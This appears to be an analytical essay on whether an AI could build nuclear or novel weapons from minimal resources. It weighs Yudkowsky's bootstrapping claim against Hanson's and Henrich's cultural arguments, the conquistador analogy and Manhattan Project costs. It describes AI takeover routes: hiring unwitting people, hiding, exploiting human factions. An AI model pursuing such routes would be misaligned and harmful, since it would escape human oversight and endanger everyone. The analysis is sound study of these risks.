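# Could an AI invent and build weapons such as nuclear arms from minimal resources?

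## What the hypothesis claims

Building nuclear weapons took mines, refineries, laboratories and the labour of a great many people. Some AI researchers think that a sufficiently intelligent machine could develop equally or more powerful weapons starting with only a computer, an internet connection, and whatever it could earn, borrow or persuade people to provide. The hypothesis is part of the wider debate about catastrophic risk from AI, but it concerns only ability. Whether an AI would pursue such weapons is a separate question with its own large literature.

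The best-known statement of the hypothesis appears in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. In the second item he asserts that a mind with high enough cognitive powers, given any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would have little difficulty working its way up to "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Such a channel carries a fair amount of information to and from the world, as an ordinary internet connection does, but includes no robots or laboratory. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects by using tiny machines to place molecules precisely. In this scenario, the AI gets online, orders what it needs from commercial firms, and pays or persuades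 someone who doesn't know who the customer is to do the handwork.

Three years later, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the same point using human history. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* (2025), an answer in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a handful of humans "started out naked on the savannah" and worked their way up to a technological civilization, although humans are "not that smart". They conclude that a superintelligence would not find it especially hard to do the same, particularly if it could start from existing human industry.

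The argument in the 2025 passage is that humans starting on the savannah managed to build weapons such as nuclear arms, so an AI that is smarter and starts with more should manage it too. This follows only if humans succeeded because of something the AI would also have, a question historians and anthropologists have written a good deal about.

The claim in the 2022 sentence goes beyond building a bomb. "Independent of human infrastructure" means doing without the farms, power stations and several million workers that even a country with nuclear weapons depends on. AI Impacts, a research group, observed in reply to Yudkowsky that an AI that killed everyone in a society like the present one would probably doom itself as well. An AI might therefore get a terrible weapon long before it could use it on everybody and survive, and it is easier to argue that an AI could get such a weapon than that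 it could become independent.

Yudkowsky does not quantify the phrase "sufficiently high" in the original wording, so if an AI tried and failed, a defender could always reply that its cognitive powers had been too low. The claim becomes testable once somebody specifies how capable the AI is, what it starts with and what it must end up with.

### Terms and origins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science and engineering. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of the case for alarm, defines superintelligence more broadly, as surpassing humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. That definition is too broad for investigating whether an AI could build overpowering weapons, because it assumes that a superintelligence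 has them.

Bootstrapping means using small resources to gain larger ones, repeatedly, until a far more advanced technology is within reach. An AI might earn money online, rent computing power with it, use that computing power to earn more, and eventually pay people to build equipment. Yudkowsky has compared this to how an intruder gains full control of a computer system by combining several minor flaws, trying another route when one is blocked.

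In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve AI at an increasing pace. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and wrote in his abstract that human survival depended on building one early. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea from Good to later writers on the "technological singularity". Good's argument explains how a machine could produce better designs, but not how it could build them. Yudkowsky takes up the step from intelligence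 to physical power in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he wrote, "as if guns had grown on trees", when guns are themselves a product of intelligence. Humans began without notable claws, teeth or armour, and an observer at the time would have seen no sign that they would one day drive tanks.

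### Where the AI starts and what it must achieve

"Minimal resources" can mean very different things. The resources in question are the knowledge, computing power, money, labour and equipment an AI starts with. Four cases cover most of what people mean by "minimal".

The most minimal starting point is to have no tools and no records, like early humans. No AI could start there, since an AI needs at least a computer and electricity. The case serves as a comparison for considering what intelligence can do by itself.

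The 2022 statement describes an AI that starts out on an internet-connected computer. The AI can read most of what humanity has published, write to people, and buy or sell things. It can't handle physical objects itself, and its owner can switch it off.

A data centre maintained by human staff gives the AI far more computing power, enough to run many copies of itself as a workforce. Anyone with the hardware can copy a trained AI at once, whereas raising and training a person takes decades. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of the time, were running at any given moment in August 2025. They put little weight on comparing these instances to a population, because they doubt that one instance will ever correspond neatly to one person. The AI in this case still depends on people to replace broken parts and pay for the power.

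An AI backed by a state's industry would have mines, reactors, machine tools and trained people under orders. The more moderate versions of the hypothesis assume resources close to these. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and it lists new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting challenges. Its argument doesn't require an AI to start with only a single computer.

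Industry that exists is not necessarily industry the AI can use. A program on a rented server does not control any of the world's steelworks. Yudkowsky and Soares write of an AI that will "just take control" of machines people have already built, but taking control is one of the steps that need an argument.

Knowing that a weapon is possible, designing it and building it are different achievements. Knowing that it is possible is useful by itself, because a researcher then knows there is a working design to find. A design is a description that would work if someone carried it out, and it remains a conjecture until someone does. Building the weapon takes materials, equipment, people and time.

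Whether a superintelligence could get nuclear weapons depends on the resources it starts with. If it has a state's industry at its disposal, the claim is hardly controversial, since states have built these weapons with ordinary human scientists. An AI with only an internet-connected computer would know that the weapon is possible, as everyone has since 1945, but how much of a design it could work out from public knowledge is open to dispute. It could not build the weapon, because that requires fissile material, the special uranium or plutonium at the core, which reading and calculation cannot produce. The AI would first have to acquire an industry, or influence over people who have one. That may be possible, but the claim that an AI could do this is different from the claim that it could find a design, and it needs its own evidence. People arguing about the hypothesis easily confuse the two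 claims.

An AI might remake a known weapon, such as a nuclear bomb, or invent one nobody has thought of. Someone remaking a known weapon has proof that it works and a long public history to study, but governments also know which materials matter and monitor them. Nobody is guarding the ingredients of an unknown weapon, but such a weapon may not be possible, or it may need more industry than a known one. Bostrom (2009) thought molecular nanotechnology might make possible weapons that "dwarf both thermonuclear bombs and biowarfare agents". Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis comes from the difference between known and unknown weapons. Critics point out that uranium is hard to get, which is a strong reply to the claim about known weapons. Yudkowsky's illustration is about an unknown weapon, and answering it means showing that no undiscovered technology is both overpowering and achievable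 with few resources, which is much harder.

### The five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares do not set their reasoning out as a proof. Spelled out for an AI that starts with little and ends with a weapon, it needs something like this:

1. Intelligence is what gave humans their technology.
2. Thought can reach much of the knowledge that the weapon requires.
3. The AI can acquire the practical skill it lacks.
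4. It can borrow the materials and industry, or grow them.
5. It can do all this before others respond.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter warns that the word "intelligence" calls to mind Einstein, who would have lost a fight with an armed man. Yudkowsky means the gap between humans and other species. On a range from amoeba to human, he writes, the whole distance from "the village idiot to Einstein" fits into a small dot. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) points out that human brains evolved under no pressure to do astrophysics or category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), yet they do both, so one set of abilities opened every science at once. This leaves open how much of our technology came from those brains and how much from large populations passing knowledge down for thousands of years. It also leaves open whether an AI could surpass humans as far as humans surpass mice.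 MIRI argues that it could, partly because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and partly because there is a precedent. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

Yudkowsky uses Go to support the second premise too, citing a related program, AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself. He also argues that a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the competing hypotheses. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, so in principle a very good reasoner might need much less data than human scientists use. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only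 if the right hypothesis is among the million and somebody can get answers to the twenty questions. A Go program can get them by playing, because the rules completely describe the game, but nobody has a complete description of how an untried material behaves. The 2023 essay concedes part of this, noting that AlphaGo, an earlier program, reasons only about positions on a board and that reasoning about the physical universe involves different kinds of problems.

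Practical skill gets much less attention in these writings. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI has no hands, so it hires firms that have their own technicians, and the person who carries out the last step needs no special ability. This is sensible when somebody already sells the skill, but it helps less with a weapon nobody has made before, because nobody has experience making it.

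Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to rely on human infrastructure for materials and industry until it no longer needs people. It would run on existing computers and use existing robots to build better robot factories. They qualify this with "we would guess", which is fair because the prediction depends on quantities such as how fast a factory can produce the parts of another factory.

The last premise is that, as Yudkowsky writes, things do not naturally happen on a timescale that makes it easy for people to react. He had already argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly an AI's abilities might rise, in a debate MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Great speed may not be essential, though. A 2008 book review on the blog Bayesian Investor found some of the chapter's claims about the pace of an AI takeover implausible, but noted that the argument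 depends only on whoever moves first having an important advantage. An AI could also gain time by going unnoticed, or because the people who noticed could not agree on what to do. For the weapon to be overpowering, the AI must end up with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all opposition.

An AI that starts from a single computer can succeed only if all five premises hold. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. Yudkowsky and his allies would reject this calculation. The 2023 essay calls the danger "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes is enough. The premises are not independent either, since an AI able to do without most experiments would probably also be good at hiring people and staying hidden. This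 reply has some force, but it is stronger for some steps than for others. An AI that fails to earn money one way can try many others, but every route to a nuclear weapon requires fissile material.

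## The argument from human history

The savannah passage in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* depends on a comparison between humans and other apes that Yudkowsky has made since at least 2008. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in most respects, yet only humans have built nuclear weapons. A modest increase in intelligence therefore seems to have made humans vastly more powerful, and a larger increase, such as from humans to a superintelligence, could add even more power.

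Whether the gain was modest depends on how one measures it. Yudkowsky notes that humans and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes and that their lines split only a few million years ago. But two species can use the same gene at different times or to very different degrees, so the overlap makes their brains look more alike than they are. In a face-to-face debate with Hanson in 2011, included in their published exchange, Yudkowsky put the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He added that four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, and concluded that enlarging a single mind achieves far more than letting several small minds talk to each other. That may be right, but a fourfold enlargement is a large change, which makes its results less surprising.

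Humans are the only species to have built nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to tell which human traits made this possible. Stout and Hecht (2017), writing on the evolution of the brain and of human culture, point out that the comparative methods of evolutionary biology are ill suited to explaining unique events. A biologist who wants to know what flight requires can compare birds, bats and insects, but only one species has developed advanced technology. Humans differ from chimpanzees in their hands, speech and length of childhood as well as in their brains, and any of these differences might have been necessary.

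Even if brains made the difference between apes and humans, the trend may not continue beyond humans. A curve through only those two points could keep rising or level off. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that brains in the human line kept growing, which suggests that each increase still brought a net benefit. He also raised the objection that brains may have grown because clever mates were attractive, in which case their growth is little evidence of what bigger brains could build.

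### "Surprised by Brains"

Yudkowsky's fullest version of the comparison is the dialogue "Surprised by Brains", posted during his 2008 debate with Hanson. In it, two observers have watched the universe up to the appearance of early humans, and the only designer they know is natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce anything complicated. One of them, the Believer, predicts that creatures with brains and language will build on each other's ideas and design whole machines within centuries.

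The Skeptic finds this absurd because animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years and have never done anything like it. The Skeptic also asks what the hominids would build with. Living things make their parts using ribosomes, the structures inside cells that assemble proteins, and a brain can't control its ribosomes. The Skeptic expects even very clever hominids to "run around on the grassy plains in really optimized patterns" until they fall over. The Believer can only answer that they'll think of a way.

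At the 2011 debate, a man in the audience objected that an AI wanting to conquer the world would need mines and factories, which take a long time to build no matter how fast the AI thinks. Yudkowsky replied with the same story from the dialogue. Humans had no access to ribosomes, so they built a separate system of production, and they did it much faster than natural selection had produced ribosomes. An AI might likewise build its own infrastructure instead of waiting for ours.

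The dialogue is a useful warning against rejecting an idea because it sounds ridiculous. The Skeptic gives sensible reasons and turns out to be wrong, but a skeptic could give equally sensible reasons for doubting a perpetual motion machine and be right. The story shows that an unprecedented change can happen, but it gives no way to estimate how likely the next one is. It also leaves out that the hominids, though they couldn't command their ribosomes, could pick up a stone and hit another stone with it from the start. An AI on a server would need somebody to do that for it.

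The Skeptic's best question is why chimpanzees would be left behind when they share 95 per cent of the hominids' genes and so should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Believer offers several guesses, including that learning might compound during childhood, or that thinking might have a threshold, so that one missing part makes the difference "between walking and flying". In his next post, Yudkowsky suggested a cascade in which the ability to model other minds improved self-knowledge. This made language possible, and language led to politics and so to stronger selection for wit. He ended this list with "or something", and said the fossil record made it hard to tell what had happened in what order.

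### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought the decisive change was the ability to share and accumulate knowledge. In his comment on the dialogue, he pointed out that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Once the ancestors of humans had evolved some improvement to the brain, chimpanzees had no way to get it. But among humans, an innovation spreads by imitation and talk, so whoever has it first doesn't stay ahead by much. Hanson asked why an AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs in the same way.

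Hanson developed this argument after the 2011 debate. Chimpanzees have some culture, he wrote, but too little. Culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough to support it, and humans passed that threshold with the help of language, free hands and wide ranges. On this account, human dominance doesn't require a great advance in brain design. Hanson also noted that whatever first appeared in humans did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their ability to do so grow faster. Accumulating knowledge explains this better than raw brainpower does, since a species that owed its power to its brains alone should have had most of that power as soon as it had the brains.

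The long delay before the bomb supports Hanson. People with modern behaviour were living in Africa 70,000 years ago, but humans first built nuclear weapons only about eighty years ago. Over that time, the number of people and the amount they knew changed far more than their brains did.

The two men agree more than they seem to. The Believer in Yudkowsky's dialogue also expects ideas to accumulate, and says that the future belongs to them. They disagree about whether a better brain would now bring another leap. If the human leap came from starting to accumulate knowledge, an AI can't repeat it, because it would be joining a process that humans have already started. It might speed that process up a great deal without leaving everyone else behind as humans left the chimpanzees.

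Other writers have used the cultural account to argue that the ape comparison is a poor guide to AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines the view of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that evolution was not selecting for the ability to absorb culture, so the ability could stay undeveloped for a long time and then improve suddenly. AI companies select for usefulness all along, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* discusses a related argument, that evolution was extremely inefficient at improving abilities until humans could pass significant knowledge between generations. On this argument, escaping that one bottleneck explains the whole leap, and there is no reason to expect sudden leaps in general.

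Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that culture lets people copy each other's tools and theories but has never improved the brain itself. An AI that rewrote its own design would be changing its equivalent of the brain, which in humans stayed more or less fixed throughout recorded history. This is a real difference between an AI and a human society, but evidence about human culture cannot show how much of an advantage it would give the AI.

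### Explorers who starved

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has collected the best-known evidence for the cultural account, much of it in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Some of it comes from what *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) calls "the lost European explorer experiment", in which capable people, stranded in a place where others live well, have to work out how to survive.

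In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed to find the North West Passage with two ships, a picked crew and food for three years. The ice trapped the ships off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. When the food ran short the men abandoned ship and tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". They survived because they knew how to do things like hunt seals through breathing holes in the ice, heat snow houses with seal-fat lamps, and strengthen bows made of weak driftwood by lashing a web of sinew to the back. Franklin's men had about two years to discover such techniques and did not. Half a century later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing and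 hunt seals, and completed the passage.

Henrich (2023) adds a case from the tropics, where the climate should suit humans, in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna. After their fishhook broke they couldn't catch fish, and they failed to make the spears and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died, and a British party with Cuna guides rescued the others.

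These cases are imperfect experiments. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, while the Inuit of the region lived in small groups, so even skilled hunters might have failed to keep so many alive. Scurvy killed some of the men, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them. Starvation also makes research difficult. Still, Amundsen's success shows that the missing knowledge could be learned, and that asking the Inuit was a far better way to get it than working it out independently.

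The loss of useful tools supports the same conclusion. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, the islanders' tools gradually became simpler. Boyd and colleagues take this as a sign that a small, isolated population cannot keep up a complicated technology. When few people practise a craft, the best of them may die before anyone has learned it properly. The Tasmanian case is disputed because a group may also give up a tool that is no longer worth the trouble, and it is hard to tell from the archaeological record which happened.

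The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better documented case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who visited in the following decades found them without kayaks, bows or the three-pronged fishing spears other Inuit used. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled the local streams. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with all these tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

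During those forty years the Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks and bows existed. They knew what these were for and roughly what they looked like, but still couldn't make them. An AI that knows nuclear weapons are possible has the same kind of head start, and the Polar Inuit's experience suggests that this knowledge may help less than expected.

Henrich concludes that technology comes mainly from "collective brains", populations whose members learn from each other. Larger and better connected populations improve their tools faster and can sustain more complex ones. Mistakes and lucky accidents also contribute, and people often understand an invention only after making it. Engineers were building steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, the science that explains them. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as happened with calculus and the telephone,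 which suggests that what they needed was already available. If this is right, a genius without records or colleagues would make little progress, perhaps improving the spear if born on the savannah 60,000 years ago.

Some psychologists give individual reasoning more credit. Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that humans are uniquely able to invent tools and traps on the spot by reasoning about cause and effect, and that learning from others adds to this ability. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain our success. Henrich thinks that culture and brains grew together, because each increase in know-how favoured brains that could absorb more of it. That makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

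All of this evidence compares people with other people. Franklin's crew and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so comparing them isolates the value of culture but doesn't show what a much better brain could do. Yudkowsky could accept all of these cases and reply that the whole crew fell within the small range of human intelligence, from the village idiot to Einstein. The cases do undermine the simpler argument that humans got their technology by being clever, so anything cleverer would get it too.

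### An AI would not start alone

An AI that starts with humanity's written record is more like Amundsen than Franklin, because it inherits the knowledge that others accumulated.

The comparison with Amundsen is limited because he learned how to live on King William Island in person, over two winters, from people who lived nearby. Franklin's ships carried an extensive library, but it didn't contain that knowledge. An AI can draw on far more text, but much tacit knowledge is missing from that too.

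If technology comes from collective brains, an AI could also form one by copying itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies already run groups of AI agents in parallel when they want the best performance, whatever the price.

Yudkowsky and Soares's guess of 200,000 simultaneous instances of GPT-5 in August 2025 allows a rough calculation. A person in full-time work puts in about 2,000 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours and an AI needs no sleep, so one instance thinking at human speed does the work of 4.38 people. The total is then:

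researcher-years per calendar year = instances × speed relative to a human × 4.38

At human speed, 200,000 instances would do about 876,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year, but they probably think faster than humans. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the output of leading AI agents in 2026 at 100 tokens per second. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 75 words per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that 500 words per second is 50 times human thinking speed. On that assumption, a human thinks at ten words per second, and the AI is 7.5 times as fast.

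| Case | Instances | Speed relative to a human | Researcher-years per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet of August 2025, human speed | 200,000 | 1 | 0.9 million |
| The same fleet at 100 tokens per second | 200,000 | 7.5 | 6.6 million |
| AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 219 million |

The middle figure is close to an estimate made by a different method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates about 7 million digital workers by comparing the number of tokens OpenAI's systems process in a day with the number a human worker "processes" by reading, thinking and writing. The agreement is partly luck, because changing the assumed speed changes the total proportionally, and nobody knows how many words are equivalent to a second of human thought.

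The guess of 200,000 instances is also old. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing power rose during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to 1.7 million. The guess dates from the middle of that growth. A fleet of the same model would be much bigger today, although newer models may need more chips per instance.

The figure of six million researcher-years measures time spent thinking, not the quality of the thinking. Epoch AI limits its own estimate to tasks that AI can already do. Like Yudkowsky's billion squirrels, two hundred thousand instances that can't solve a problem won't become able to solve it just by spending longer on it.

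The calculation also assumes that progress grows in proportion to the number of instances. In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky himself said that hiring twice as many researchers produces twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. If progress instead grew with the square root of the number of minds working at once, quadrupling the staff would only double the output. The 200,000 instances would then count as 447, each doing about 33 researcher-years in a year, for a total of roughly 14,700. A human programme with 10,000 scientists would count as 100. The AI fleet's advantage would fall from about 660 to 1 to about 150 to 1, which is still enormous. The square root is only an illustration, and the true reduction could be larger for the AI. People who trained in different places make different mistakes, while copies of one model share their blind spots and are likely to try the same things.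 Henrich's collective brains improve their tools partly through accidents and odd combinations, and identical minds would produce fewer of those.

The argument from human history leaves out the time spent waiting for test results. If a test takes three months, 200,000 instances of an AI still have to wait three months for the result, and they can't run the test at all without equipment and someone to operate it.

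Finally, the instances in the estimate were busy answering customers on computers owned by someone else. An AI that starts with a single internet-connected computer would have to buy that computing power, steal it, or persuade the owner to provide it.

### The conquistadors

People have often taken over large countries with very few resources of their own. In an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that a conqueror does not need to begin with more power than everyone else combined.

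Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had over 200,000. Cortés gathered local allies on the way to the capital, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and tried to rule through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. A rebellion then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 leading a huge alliance and took the city.

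Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a meeting with the emperor, captured him in an ambush and governed through him for months. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, then the centre of world trade, against enemies who in several battles had more guns than he did.

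Kokotajlo thinks better technology is only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home. He suggests that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents hadn't. They knew when they could break a promise and which groups they could turn against each other. An AI with a similar edge might therefore not need any new physical technology. It could advise one human faction against others and end up in control of the winners.

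Kokotajlo acknowledged in the essay that he was not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail, and he wrote that they don't prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

Readers of the essay immediately pointed to disease, since the peoples of the Americas had no resistance to European infections and smallpox killed enormous numbers of them. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor, that it killed his allies too, and that a large army still defended the capital in 1521. Critics answered that by then the disease had wrecked the Aztec chain of command. In Peru, a plague and a civil war were under way when Pizarro arrived. Neither plague nor civil war played any part in Afonso's success,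 so his case matters most to the argument. But he captured ports and didn't try to conquer the empires behind them, and strong states have often taken ports from other states. The case for small forces conquering whole empires therefore rests on Mexico and Peru, and disease helped the conquerors in both.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that these forces were small. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors took Tenochtitlán, so the Spaniards were roughly one per cent of the army or less. The conquest could be described as a revolt by the Aztecs' subjects and rivals, which the Spaniards joined and later betrayed. Kokotajlo thinks this supports his view, because he expects a clever AI to win allies too. But the conquest still needed a large army, and that army was already there and had its own reasons to fight.

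The expeditions also kept their links to home. Extra Spaniards and siege weapons reached Cortés before the final assault. In Peru, Inca rebels destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but the Spaniards held on. Kokotajlo grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have gotten an audience because they claimed to represent a powerful king. Soldiers can live on local food and water, but an AI's computers need electricity and spare parts from an industry that its opponents may control, and those opponents could cut off the supply.

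Another reader asked why such takeovers are so rare today, when many weak or divided countries seem vulnerable, and suggested that other powers would now punish the attempt. No other power did so when the Spaniards attacked the Aztecs. The Aztecs also had no warning of what the Spaniards intended, whereas people have been writing about AI takeovers for decades.

For an AI that wanted nuclear weapons, the conquistadors are still a closer precedent than the first humans. Fissile material comes from industries that states own and guard, and Cortés got hold of other people's resources by turning those people against each other. But he and his men had swords and could take a ruler hostage in person, and European craftsmen already knew how to make their weapons, so their success is no evidence about inventing new ones. Human prehistory does show that creatures with no technology can eventually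 produce weapons their ancestors could not have imagined. This took tens of thousands of years, billions of people and a great deal of trial and error, and an AI could shorten the process only as far as thinking can replace trying things out.

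## What the first atomic bombs took

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of how much of the work of making a new weapon is thinking, because its records show what each site spent. It also employed many of the best physicists of the time, so it had about as much intelligence available as any human project has had.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the basic idea in London in 1933. If an atom struck by a neutron (one of the particles in atomic nuclei) released energy and two more neutrons, those could strike further atoms and start a chain reaction. Szilard didn't know which element would do this, and he spent years considering the wrong ones. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin who were looking for something else, found that uranium struck by neutrons produced a much lighter element. The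 physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained to them that the uranium nucleus had split, a process now called fission. The US Army took over the American bomb programme in 1942 and tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. This was six and a half years after the discovery of fission, which itself came about five years after Szilard's idea.

A better mind could probably have found fission sooner. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without noticing. That year Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. Physicists had good evidence of fission four years before anyone interpreted it correctly. A tireless and well-read AI might avoid that kind of delay.

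### Where the money went

The United States spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project up to the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. It presents figures from *Atomic Audit* (1998), the standard study of what American nuclear weapons have cost, edited by Stephen Schwartz. Workers made the fissile material at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

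| Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 (millions of dollars) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Producing fissile material (Oak Ridge and Hanford) | 1,578 | 83.5% |
| Other special materials | 130 | 6.9% |
| Designing the weapon (Los Alamos) | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked in mid-1944 at nearly 130,000 people, about two thirds of them construction workers. A map in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows several hundred sites across the United States, including universities, factories and military bases.

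A few physicists could come up with the idea of the atomic bomb, but making the material for it took a large industry. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the material, together cost 21 times as much as Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. Even if an AI had given finished drawings to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, on his first day, and had made all other research unnecessary too, it would have cut the bill by less than 8 per cent. Groves would still have needed the factories.

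This calculation slightly understates what intelligence could have saved, because ignorance also made the factories more expensive. In 1942 nobody knew which way of producing the material would work, so Groves had several kinds of plant built at once. Two of those at Oak Ridge, K-25 and Y-12, had the same purpose and cost around $500 million each. An adviser who knew which methods would work might have told him to leave out Y-12. If the adviser had also supplied all the research and design for free, the total would have fallen by a third, to about $14 billion in 1996 dollars. An adviser who knew of methods from later decades could have saved more, so the Manhattan Project is a better guide to the maximum cost of a first bomb than to the minimum.

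We also can't tell from the costs which steps delayed the bombs. Scientists at Los Alamos had settled the design of the uranium bomb months before Oak Ridge had made enough uranium for one. Their other design gave them far more trouble, and they worked on it almost until the test. Faster thinking would have helped with that design, but not with the first, which was already settled.

The United States could easily afford all this. According to Brookings, the Manhattan Project had cost $20 billion in 1996 dollars by August 1945, while the country had spent $24 billion on small arms and $64 billion on tanks. The whole war cost about $3.3 trillion, so the bomb accounted for about 0.6 per cent of it. An AI starting from a single computer would not have an economy like that to draw on.

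### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials were wondering who would be next, a question they called the "Nth country" problem. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, decided to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could design one using only unclassified technology.

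Records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, describe the arrangements. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both recently finished their doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them the following March, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory. They were to design a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations" if it built a few. They could read anything that was not secret and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, because they might have realized from an expert's raised eyebrows that their approach was wrong.

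The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and their design had its "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then spent months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere. They didn't learn whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the one at Hiroshima.

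The physicists attributed their success partly to knowing that a bomb was possible and having twenty years of published research to read, advantages that the scientists of the 1940s lacked. The Polar Inuit who lost their kayaks also knew that kayaks were possible, but they had nothing to read about them. An AI trained on most of what humanity has published has at least the same advantages in designing a known weapon as Dobson and Selden had.

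Dobson and Selden were above-average physicists, though. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore chose its staff carefully, and he put these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had a weapons laboratory's library and computers. The Energy Department has blacked out the report's main conclusions and nearly everything about the design, so outsiders cannot check the laboratory's judgment that the design was sound.

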